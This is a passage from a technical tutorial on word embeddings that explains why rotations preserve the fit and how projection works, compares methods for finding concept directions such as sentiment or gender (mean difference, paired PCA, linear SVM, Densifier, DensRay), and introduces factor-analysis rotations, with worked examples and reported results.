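# Finding and removing concepts in word embeddings by rotation and projection

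## Word vectors, rotations and projections

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called its vector, typically 100 to 1,000 numbers long. A program learns the table from a large body of text (the corpus), using only which words occur near each other, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Researchers use the vectors to measure how similar two words are and as input to other language software.

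The vectors also carry information about concepts such as sentiment or gender, usually spread across all their coordinates. Rotating the axes of the space can gather this information into one or a few coordinates, and a projection then keeps or deletes those coordinates. Neither operation requires retraining the vectors.

### From co-occurrence to vectors

The two best-known methods for learning word vectors are word2vec, from Google, and GloVe, from Stanford. Both rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the words appearing near a word reveal its meaning, and both learn two tables of vectors. One table contains a word vector wᵢ for each word i, which represents it as the word under study. The other contains a context vector cᵢ, which represents it as a neighbour of another word. Both methods combine the two tables only through dot products wᵢ·cⱼ, where wᵢ·cⱼ is the sum of the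 products of the matching coordinates of wᵢ and cⱼ.

In the skip-gram version of word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe, the task is to predict the neighbours of each word in the corpus. The probability that word j turns up near word i is

p(j | i) = exp(wᵢ·cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wᵢ·cₖ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 words or more that sum is too expensive to compute at every step, so Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours the program draws a few random words as false neighbours (5 to 20 for a small corpus, 2 to 5 for a large one). It then adjusts the vectors to increase

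log σ(wᵢ·cⱼ) + Σₖ log σ(−wᵢ·cₖ),

where k now runs over the false neighbours and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Dot products of real pairs go up and those of false pairs go down.

GloVe starts from a table of counts instead. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water* and *fashion*, which do not separate the two, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. Ratios of probabilities therefore pick out the relevant words, and since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, differences between vectors can represent them if the dot products match log counts:

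wᵢ·cⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ.

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, and the constants bᵢ and b̃ⱼ account for how common each word is overall. The program minimises the weighted squared errors, giving rare pairs small weights and capping the weight of frequent ones. Pennington and colleagues use the sum wᵢ + cᵢ as the final word vector because it did slightly better in their tests.

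Word2vec and GloVe are closely related. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a matrix of pointwise mutual information (PMI), shifted by a constant. The PMI of two words is log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))], which is positive when they occur together more often than expected by chance. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) describes word2vec and GloVe within one scheme, in which both fit the dot products wᵢ·cⱼ to a logarithm of co-occurrence but differ in their loss functions, weights on word pairs and free constants. The fit is approximate because a few hundred dimensions cannot in general reproduce a matrix with hundreds of thousands of rows.

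### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

where |u| = √(u·u) is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part. Analogy tests use it too: to answer "a is to b as c is to what?", Pennington and colleagues look for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c.

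Cosine is defined for a pair of vectors. As *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) notes, a vector on its own reflects no property of its word, and meaning appears only in comparison with other vectors.

### Rotations, and why the axes are arbitrary

Write a word vector x as a column of d numbers, and write the new axes as the rows of a d × d matrix Q. Each coordinate of Qx is then the dot product of x with one row of Q, that is, how far x extends along that axis. Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. In plain terms, the new axes all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. "Rotation" here means multiplication by any such matrix, so mirror reflections count as well. That a rotation preserves dot products takes two lines:

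(Qx)·(Qy) = (Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy  
= xᵀIy = x·y.

Lengths, distances and angles all follow from dot products, so a rotation preserves them too.

In two dimensions, for example, Q could have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). It would then map the word vector (1, 2) to (0.6 + 1.6, −0.8 + 1.2) = (2.2, 0.4), and the word vector (2, 1) to (2.0, −1.0). Every coordinate changes, but the dot product is still 4 (2 + 2 before, 4.4 − 0.4 after) and the squared distance is still 2 (1 + 1 before, 0.04 + 1.96 after). Both vectors still have a squared length of 5, so their cosine is still 4/5 = 0.8.

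Suppose the same rotation Q is applied to both tables after training, so that every wᵢ becomes Qwᵢ and every cⱼ becomes Qcⱼ. Each dot product wᵢ·cⱼ stays the same, and so does every word2vec probability and every GloVe error. The rotated tables therefore fit the corpus exactly as well as the originals, whichever of the infinitely many rotations is used. Because the objective doesn't favour any set of axes, an individual coordinate of a word vector usually means nothing.

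*Word Embeddings (2020)*, a study of how stable embeddings are, describes each new training run on the same corpus as landing in a random orientation. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proves a version of this: if two runs give nearly the same cosines, then under mild conditions one table is nearly a rotated copy of the other. Zobnin also trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of word2vec, and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate. The two models' lists had far less in common on the original axes than on the leading axes of a standard set computed from the data. Yin and Shen, in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018), treat all rotated copies of an embedding as equivalent. Adding the same vector to every word, unlike rotating, changes the dot products. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) points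 out that the matrix behind the embedding can then no longer be recovered from them, whereas it can be after a rotation.

Rotation is only one of the changes that preserve the fit. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, every product wᵢ·cⱼ stays the same, and so does the fit. But the words (1, 2) and (2, 1) become (2, 2) and (4, 1), and their cosine rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. In general, we can apply any invertible matrix A to the word vectors if we apply (A⁻¹)ᵀ to the context vectors. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that only rotations, with or without a uniform rescaling, preserve every cosine. In 300 dimensions, an invertible matrix has 90,000 free parameters and a rotation has 44,850, so about half of the freedom that training leaves open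 affects the similarities. Carrington and colleagues warn that one embedding may score better than another on word tasks partly because of this arbitrary choice.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why repeated runs are nearly rotations of each other, using a simplified model of word2vec. If the two tables start out as rotated copies of each other, idealised gradient training keeps them in balance, and the lopsided solutions never arise.

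The argument is also limited to the objective, and the procedure that optimises it can still treat the axes as special. Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, which sets a separate step size for each coordinate. The trained vectors may therefore keep a trace of the original axes, but the quality of the fit gives no reason to expect a concept to lie along one of them.

### Subspaces and projections

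A subspace is a flat region through the origin: a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Choose k directions b₁, …, bₖ of length 1, at right angles to each other. The subspace B they span contains every vector that one can build by scaling and adding them. Its complement contains every vector at right angles to all of them, and has d − k dimensions. Any word vector splits in exactly one way into a part in each:

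x = x_B + x_⊥, where x_B = (b₁·x)b₁ + … + (bₖ·x)bₖ.

Orthogonal projection keeps either x_B or x_⊥ and drops the other. If b₁, …, bₖ are the first k rows of Q, the first k coordinates of Qx describe x_B and the rest describe x_⊥. Deleting the subspace therefore means setting the first k coordinates of Qx to zero.

Deleting the first coordinate of the two words at (2.2, 0.4) and (2.0, −1.0) leaves 0.4 and −1.0. The two fairly similar words now point in opposite directions, and their cosine falls from 0.8 to −1, while their squared distance falls only from 2 to 1.96. The cosine changes so much because the deleted coordinate held 97% of the first word's squared length and 80% of the second's, and cosine does not depend on how short the remainders are. This case is extreme because a single remaining coordinate allows only a cosine of 1 or −1. Deleting one coordinate out of 300 will usually change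 the cosine much less. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of axes. If the first coordinate is deleted before the rotation instead, the words (1, 2) and (2, 1) keep the numbers 2 and 1, and their cosine is 1.

Multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation in this example and recovers the original vectors. The projection loses information because it gives the same vector to any two words that differed only along the deleted axis. No later calculation on the projected vectors can separate those words.

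Neither rotation nor projection shows that a coordinate means anything. Any direction of length 1 can be a row of Q, even one picked at random, and the rotated table will then have a coordinate for it. Zobnin showed that if each coordinate is scored by how far similar words have similar values on it, the total over all coordinates is the same after every rotation. A rotation can therefore make some coordinates easier to interpret only by making others harder to interpret. To call one of them a sentiment coordinate, a researcher needs evidence from the words themselves, usually a list of words with known sentiment. A program can also learn the rotation from such a list.

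### The linear subspace hypothesis

Gathering a concept into a few coordinates can work only if the information about it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. The assumption that it does is called the linear subspace hypothesis. It began as an unstated premise of a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 for removing gender bias from word embeddings. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues named the premise the gender subspace hypothesis and noted that if a word's gender bias is defined as the length of x_B, deleting x_B removes all of that bias. Information about gender may still be present in x_⊥.

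Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested the premise that gender bias is linear. They saw no reason in advance why something so complex should be, so they built non-linear versions of the 2016 method, which map the vectors into a larger space with a non-linear function and delete a subspace there. They then trained a classifier to tell male-associated from female-associated words. On word2vec vectors, its accuracy was 97.4% before any deletion, 70.2% after the linear deletion, and between 71.5% and 72.0% after three non-linear ones. On GloVe vectors, its accuracy was 75.7% after the linear deletion, about the same after two of the non-linear ones, and 91.4% after the third.

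They conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, and add that some other non-linear method might do better. The results seem to support only the narrower claim that the non-linear methods they tested did not beat a linear subspace. Guessing would give about 50%, so a good deal of information about gender survived every version, and the experiment does not show that the linear subspace held all of it.

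A concept can be flat and still need more than one direction. In embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the twelve months form a rough circle, because how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. A circle lies in a plane and needs two coordinates, because along any single axis months from different parts of the year fall close together. Their theory also predicts smaller waves in further dimensions, with two, three or more cycles a year, so the plane holds only the largest share of the pattern.

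The number of dimensions to remove is a choice for gender, too. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a single direction, while the interactive article *Steering Word Embeddings* removes ten from 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and calls the flat subspace an approximation. Removing too few directions leaves part of the concept in the complement, while removing too many also deletes unrelated information.

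## Finding a concept direction from labelled words

A concept direction is easiest to find from a list of labelled words, such as positive and negative ones. A program uses this list to compute a unit vector q, which becomes the first row of the rotation Q. The first coordinate of a rotated word vector x is then q·x, which is the word's score on the concept. Every word in the vocabulary gets a score this way, including the unlabelled ones.

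The methods compute q from the labels in different ways. We can compare them using four made-up words with two-dimensional embeddings. The positive words are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the negative words are (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Both coordinates are higher for the positive words, so both axes contain sentiment information.

### The difference of two class means

The shortest procedure averages the positive words' vectors into m₊ and the negative words' vectors into m₋, subtracts one from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

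q = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|.

In the example, m₊ = (1.5, 1.5) and m₋ = (−0.5, −0.5). The difference is (2, 2), so q = (1, 1)/√2. Both positive words score 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and both negative words score −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

Researchers often start from pairs of opposites, called seed words, and average the differences between the vectors in each pair. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, describe this as the standard method. For a danger scale, the seeds are *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* on one side and *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* on the other. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so it doesn't matter which safe word goes with which dangerous one. Rathore, Dev and colleagues point out in *VERB* (2021) that without pairs, the two lists can have different lengths. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018),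 in *SemAxis*, used many such axes to compare how online communities use words. Their sentiment axis outperformed the best methods of the time for building sentiment word lists suited to one community.

The method is still used on newer kinds of model. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) includes it as one way to extract a concept from a language model's internal vectors. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) applies it to pictures with a word written on them. Each picture is paired with a control that has scrambled lettering on the same background. The direction for the word is the average difference between the vectors of each picture and its control, taken over 96 backgrounds. The backgrounds largely cancel because they are the same within each pair.

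Word lists rarely match that well, and any other difference between the two lists ends up in q. If the positive words are also more formal than the negative ones, q will mix sentiment with formality.

### The main axis of paired differences

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten word pairs, including *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*, from a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News. The ten difference vectors aren't parallel, as they would be if the words in each pair differed only in gender. This is partly because words have other uses (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation), partly because each pair has its own stereotypes, and partly because of chance in the word counts.

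To test how well each pair captures gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as *waitress*, and words associated with women or men by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then classified each word as female or male by which word in the pair had the closer vector. The classification was correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words with *she* and *he*, 75% and 87% with *Mary* and *John*, and 84% and 75% with *female* and *male*.

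Principal component analysis (PCA) can combine such pairs. Write z₁, …, z_p for the difference vectors. PCA finds the unit vector q that maximises

(q·z₁)² + … + (q·z_p)²,

which is the line along which the differences extend furthest. It then finds the best line at right angles to the first, and so on. For the ten gender pairs, the first of these components accounted for most of the variance. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared this with ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, where the components declined slowly and evenly. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each component accounts for roughly a tenth. The gender pairs therefore share a direction that chance would not produce.

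Standard PCA software first subtracts the mean from the data, which can give the wrong direction when the data are paired differences. Suppose the pairs in the four-word example are (2, 1) with (−1, 0), and (1, 2) with (0, −1). The differences are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their sum of squares is largest along (1, 1)/√2, the correct direction. Subtracting their mean, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). PCA then returns (1, −1)/√2, a direction along which the two classes have the same average.

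Rathore and colleagues note that paired differences do not need centring. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for language models, offers a variant that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, so each pair contributes z/2 and −z/2, whose mean is zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* flips the sign of each difference at random, which has nearly the same effect.

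PCA also does not determine the sign of q, because q and −q give the same sum of squares. *EasySteer* compares the average score of the positive examples with that of the negative examples and reverses q if the positive average is lower.

### The normal of a linear SVM

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places a flat boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, its normal, can serve as q. In the four-word example, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and its normal is again (1, 1)/√2.

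Real classes usually overlap, so the program accepts some words on the wrong side at a price. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it minimises

½|w|² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)),

and q is w scaled to length 1. The constant C sets the price of errors. Words far out on the correct side contribute nothing to the sum, so the words near the boundary determine the direction.

The choice between the SVM normal and the mean difference can matter a good deal when words of the same class vary widely in some irrelevant respect. Take the positive words (1, 5) and (1, −1) and the negative words (−1, 1) and (−1, −5). The first coordinate separates them perfectly, and the SVM normal is (1, 0). The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the mean difference points along (1, 2), which gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. In that direction, the positive word (1, −1) scores lower than the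 negative word (−1, 1).

Because the boundary can tilt freely, it can also easily fit noise. In 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 301 words, whatever their labels, as long as the vectors have no special alignment. Perfect separation of a short training list is therefore no evidence that the embedding represents the concept. *On the Learnability of Concepts* (2020) controls for this by using linear classifiers to compare word lists from LIWC, a dictionary of psychological and topical categories, with random word lists. The LIWC categories passed the statistical tests in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings.

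Erk and Apidianaki ran into the same problem when they fitted directions to human ratings, such as how dangerous people think various animals are. Most of their categories had about 50 words, and the GloVe vectors had 300 coordinates. Every direction fitted its ratings perfectly, but so did directions fitted to ratings they had shuffled among the words. On words left out of the fitting, the directions fitted to the real ratings put only 54% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for directions from seed words and about 50% for guessing. Combining the ratings with the seeds raised the figure to 80%, probably because the seeds ruled out most of the meaningless directions.

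### Densifier

*Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) introduced Densifier, which learns the whole rotation from labels. It gathers a concept into k chosen coordinates, where k is often 1. It can also reserve coordinates for several concepts at once, on the assumption that they do not overlap.

Let P be the matrix that keeps the k chosen coordinates and drops the rest, and let z = x_v − x_w be the difference between the vectors of two labelled words. Then |PQz| is the distance between the two words in the chosen coordinates after the rotation. Densifier has two objectives:

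- maximise the sum of |PQz| over pairs of words with different labels;
- minimise the sum of |PQz| over pairs with the same label.

A weight α between 0 and 1 combines them into one loss to minimise,

L(Q) = −α Σ_≠ |PQz| + (1 − α) Σ_= |PQz|,

where Σ_≠ runs over the pairs with different labels and Σ_= over those with the same label. Q must remain orthogonal. Otherwise the program could lower the loss without limit just by stretching the space.

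The program improves Q by gradient descent. For a single coordinate, |PQz| is the absolute value of q·z. Its gradient with respect to q is z if q·z is positive and −z if it is negative. Each step therefore moves q towards the differences between classes and away from the differences within them. The other rows of Q have zero gradient, so they do not change.

After such a step the rows no longer have length 1 or stand at right angles. Densifier repairs this with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any square matrix as

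Q′ = USVᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal and S is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors. Dropping S gives Q = UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix closest to Q′.

In the four-word example, the original axes give the starting rows q = (1, 0) and (0, 1). The differences between classes are (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), which average (2, 2). Both differences within classes are (1, −1). With averages in place of sums and α = ½, the step direction is ½(2, 2) − ½(1, −1) = (0.5, 1.5). A step size of 2 changes q to (2, 3). The closest orthogonal matrix to one with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1) has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, so a single step reaches the same direction as the earlier methods. Restoring orthogonality also turns the second row, although only the first had a gradient.

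A step size of 1 stops short, at about (0.86, 0.51), and a step size of 5 overshoots to (0.51, 0.86). Rothe and colleagues found that training was sensitive to the step size. They started with a step size of 5 and reduced it by 1% at each iteration, using 100 word pairs at a time. At first Q changed more or less at random. Then the loss fell steeply over about 50 iterations and levelled off. The whole process took less than five minutes.

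#### What Densifier achieved in 2016

Rothe and colleagues tested the method on word2vec embeddings in five languages. They measured success with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With one coordinate per concept, τ on English test words was 0.622 for sentiment and 0.623 for concreteness. It was only 0.361 for word frequency, even though that test was easier because its training and test words overlapped. They suggest that frequency scored lower because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur. Negative words tend to occur in negative contexts, but a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one.

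The method needed only about 300 labelled words to get results close to those with thousands. On a public benchmark for the sentiment of words and phrases in tweets, a list of 77 words gave a τ of 0.627, compared with 0.654 for a list of 12,601 words and 0.626 for the winner of the original competition.

They also tested how much useful information a few coordinates hold. They trained a neural network to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive and negative labels that are correct with the share of positive and negative tweets it finds. F1 was 0.623 with all 400 dimensions, 0.620 with 40 and 0.608 with 4. Training was about 44 times faster with 4 dimensions than with 400. The score fell more on Czech film reviews, from 0.802 with 400 dimensions to 0.769 with 4. The networks also received word scores from existing sentiment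 dictionaries, so the four coordinates were not their only source of sentiment information.

Training a small embedding from the start does not achieve the same result. A 60-dimensional word2vec embedding of the same tweets gave a τ of 0.568, compared with 0.661 for the 400-dimensional one. Densifier could concentrate the sentiment information in a single coordinate, but word2vec seems to need hundreds of dimensions to learn it from text.

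### DensRay

In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze (2019) replaced the distances in Densifier's objective with squared distances. The problem then has an exact solution, which they named DensRay, so Densifier's random steps and repairs are no longer needed.

For one coordinate, the squared distance between two words is

(q·z)² = (qᵀz)(zᵀq) = qᵀ(zzᵀ)q,

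where zzᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. Since q is the same for every pair, one can add up the matrices first. With n_≠ pairs of words with different labels and n_= pairs with the same label, define

A = (1/n_≠) Σ_≠ zzᵀ − (1/n_=) Σ_= zzᵀ.

The next step is to find the unit vector q that maximizes qᵀAq, the average squared distance between the classes along q minus the average squared distance within them.

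The answer comes from the eigenvectors of A. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Av = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A is symmetric, so it has d eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1 at right angles to each other. Put their eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Any unit vector q is a combination c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d with c₁² + … + c_d² = 1, and therefore

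qᵀAq = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d².

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁. It equals λ₁ when q = v₁, which puts all the weight on the first term. Applying the same argument to the sum of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ gives the main axis of paired differences in PCA. All the eigenvectors, in this order, are the rows of Q.

#### The four-word example by hand

DensRay normally scales every word vector to length 1 first. The calculation below omits this step to keep the numbers simple. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

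The differences between classes are (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their matrices zzᵀ are [4 4; 4 4], [9 3; 3 1], [1 3; 3 9] and [4 4; 4 4], with an average of [4.5 3.5; 3.5 4.5]. Both differences within classes are (1, −1), so the average there is [1 −1; −1 1]. Subtracting gives

A = [3.5 4.5; 4.5 3.5].

Multiplying A by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). The eigenvalues are therefore 8 and −1, and the new axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

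| Label | Original vector | First new coordinate | Second new coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| positive | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| negative | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| negative | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The first coordinate separates the classes completely. The second contains no information about the label, since each class has one word at 0.71 and one at −0.71. Each axis's eigenvalue is the average squared distance between classes minus the average squared distance within them, which is 8 − 0 = 8 for the first axis and 1 − 2 = −1 for the second.

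#### How DensRay relates to the mean difference

That DensRay and the mean difference agree here is no accident. Dufter and Schütze also give a version for graded labels, such as ratings from −3 to 3, in which each pair of words counts in proportion to −l(v)l(w), where l(w) is the label of word w. Pairs with strong and opposite labels then count most. If the labels add up to zero, multiplying out the sum over all pairs leaves

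A = 2ssᵀ, where s = Σ l(w)x_w.

The top eigenvector of this matrix is s scaled to length 1. When the labels are +1 and −1 and the two lists are the same length, s is the sum of the positive vectors minus the sum of the negative ones, so it points in the same direction as m₊ − m₋. The worked example averages the two groups of pairs separately, which adds only a correction that shrinks as the lists grow.

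So for balanced lists, DensRay gives essentially the same direction as the mean difference. Dufter and Schütze suggest using its second eigenvector as a second dimension for the concept, but when A = 2ssᵀ, all the other eigenvalues are zero, so the remaining axes have no meaningful order. With lists of unequal length, the other eigenvectors also depend on how spread out the words in each class are.

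#### Comparison with Densifier and the SVM

Dufter and Schütze reran the 2016 experiments after removing overlaps between training and test words, and added linear SVMs. The values are again Kendall's τ, with one coordinate per concept.

| Task | Densifier | DensRay | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Czech | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| Sentiment, German | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Sentiment, Spanish | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
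| Sentiment, French | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| Sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Sentiment, English tweets, trial words | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Sentiment, English tweets, test words | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| Concreteness, English | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

Densifier and DensRay perform almost equally well, and the SVM beats both on every task, though only very slightly on English news. The SVM's lead surprised Dufter and Schütze. A possible reason is that the SVM can tilt q away from directions in which words of the same class vary widely, while a mean difference cannot.

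Densifier was also less reliable. Dufter and Schütze trained each method on 40 random subsets of the English concreteness list at each of several sizes. With 512 and with 2,048 words, at least one Densifier run did far worse than the others. These poor runs disappeared when they left out the step that makes Q orthogonal again, so that step seems to cause them. DensRay has no random steps and no settings to tune, and Dufter and Schütze recommend it over Densifier.

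### Choosing a method and the number of dimensions

The linear SVM has the best record for scoring unseen words when at least a few hundred labelled words are available. For graded labels, support vector regression, its counterpart for numerical ratings, did slightly better in the same study (0.655 against 0.641 on concreteness). The mean difference is safer with only a handful of seed words, because it has no adjustable parameters that could fit noise. Paired PCA suits words that form natural pairs and concepts that may need several directions.

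However, the ranking depends on the purpose. In Dufter and Schütze's word-analogy tests, DensRay was slightly better than the SVM on the harder analogies. Rathore and colleagues learned gender directions from lists of male and female first names and compared them by deleting each one from the embedding. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which scores how strongly two sets of words are associated with two others, where zero means no difference. Deleting the mean difference lowered the score from 1.59 to 1.10, and deleting the SVM normal lowered it to 0.95. The mean difference did better on another measure, which compares how occupations rank by similarity to the average male word and to the average female word. That measure uses class means, which may favour the mean difference.

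One dimension is enough for placing words on a single scale. When Rothe and colleagues varied the size of Densifier's subspace, the sentiment results hardly changed, even at one dimension. By contrast, the results got worse when they kept fewer than 200 of the original coordinates, or fewer than 100 of the embedding's leading principal components. But their labels had only two values, so the test could not measure finer distinctions. They expected separating fear, sadness and anger to take more dimensions.

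The method can also limit how many directions a researcher finds. A mean difference gives only one, and an SVM gives a second only if the researcher deletes the first and trains again. *Steering Word Embeddings* notes that paired PCA cannot find more directions than there are pairs. Ten gender pairs therefore show at most ten dimensions, even if the concept has more. The article advises looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues.

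Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) examined this drop for gender pairs in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. The fall after the first component supports keeping at least that one. The later components are harder to judge because quirks of single pairs, such as *man* also being a verb, produce variance too. A stricter rule is to keep another component only if it improves predictions for words outside the training list.

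### Signs of a bad direction

Low correlation on held-out words is the clearest warning that a direction is poor. Erk and Apidianaki found that directions from seed words varied widely in quality. For gender, the directions put 85% of pairs of professions and 87% of pairs of first names in the same order as human raters. For the speed of sports and the intelligence of animals, the figures were 46% and 48%, no better than guessing. Adding human ratings raised these last two figures to 78% and 79%, so the embedding apparently contained information that the seed words alone had not captured.

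A direction that changes with the word list is also suspect. Erk and Apidianaki describe a check by Lucy and colleagues that leaves out one seed word at a time, computes the direction from the others, and tests whether the missing word falls on the same side as the rest of its list. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected seed lists from earlier studies and found that researchers often reuse lists made for another context, including the social biases in them. They propose projecting the whole vocabulary onto the direction and checking that the two seed lists end up far apart.

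Stability across embeddings is not enough to show that a direction measures the intended concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations along *she* minus *he* in a word2vec and a GloVe embedding, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. But the word2vec scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are.

Finally, it helps to read the words at both ends of a direction. On tweets, Densifier's most positive words included *#blessed* and *#happy*, although its training list contained no hashtags, which suggests that the direction had captured something general. The concreteness direction is less convincing because it may partly separate nouns from adjectives. Its ten most concrete words, among them *tree*, *truck* and *kitchen*, are all nouns, and nine of its ten most abstract words are adjectives, such as *obvious*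 and *reasonable*. In Erk and Apidianaki's study, the size direction from seed words ranked *ant* as the third-largest of 13 animals, behind *whale* and *mammoth*.

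## Finding concept directions without labels

Labelled words can only locate a concept that somebody has already thought of. To find which concepts an embedding contains, a program can search for a good rotation using only the vectors. A person then reads the words with the highest values on each new coordinate and tries to name that coordinate.

### Simple structure

The idea comes from factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain the answers to many questions by a few underlying factors. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, illustrate it with a questionnaire about engineering that has three questions about problem solving and three about interest in the subject. Before rotation, every question has a sizeable value on both factors. For example, the question about defining a problem has 0.76 and −0.39, and the one about being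 fascinated by engineering has 0.67 and 0.63. After rotation, the first has 0.83 and 0.15 and the second has 0.16 and 0.91, so the factors are easy to name.

Psychologists call this pattern simple structure. In a word embedding, the words take the place of the questions. The aim is to find a rotation after which each word has only a few large coordinates and each coordinate is large for only a few words.

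The Crawford-Ferguson criterion measures how far a table is from this pattern. Let λᵢⱼ be coordinate j of word i after the rotation, with p words and m coordinates. The program looks for the rotation that minimises

f = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠l} λᵢⱼ²λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σ_{i≠l} λᵢⱼ²λₗⱼ².

The first sum is high when single words have several large coordinates. The second is high when many words have large values on the same coordinate. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

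| Criterion | κ | What it weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | only the first sum |
| Varimax | 1/p | mostly the first sum |
| Parsimax | (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) | both sums equally, allowing for their number of terms |
| Factor parsimony | 1 | only the second sum |

The values for varimax and parsimax are tiny because an embedding has far more words than coordinates, so the second sum has far more terms.

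A rotation leaves the length of each word vector unchanged. For every word, the quantity

(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ²)² = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ + Σ_{j≠l} λᵢⱼ²λᵢₗ²

is therefore constant, and making the products small is the same as making the fourth powers large. If a rotation by 45 degrees moves the word (1, 1) to (√2, 0), the sum of its fourth powers rises from 2 to 4 and the sum of its products falls from 2 to 0. Squares could not do this job, because their sum is the same after every rotation.

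Rewriting the second sum in the same way shows that minimising f means maximising

Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ − κ Σⱼ Sⱼ², where Sⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢⱼ².

Sⱼ is the share of the table's total squared length that falls on coordinate j. The total is fixed, so the penalty is smallest when all coordinates have equal shares. A higher κ discourages rotations that put a large part of every word's vector on one general coordinate.

### Rotating word2vec and GloVe vectors

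Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on about 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491. They rotated both embeddings using each of the four criteria.

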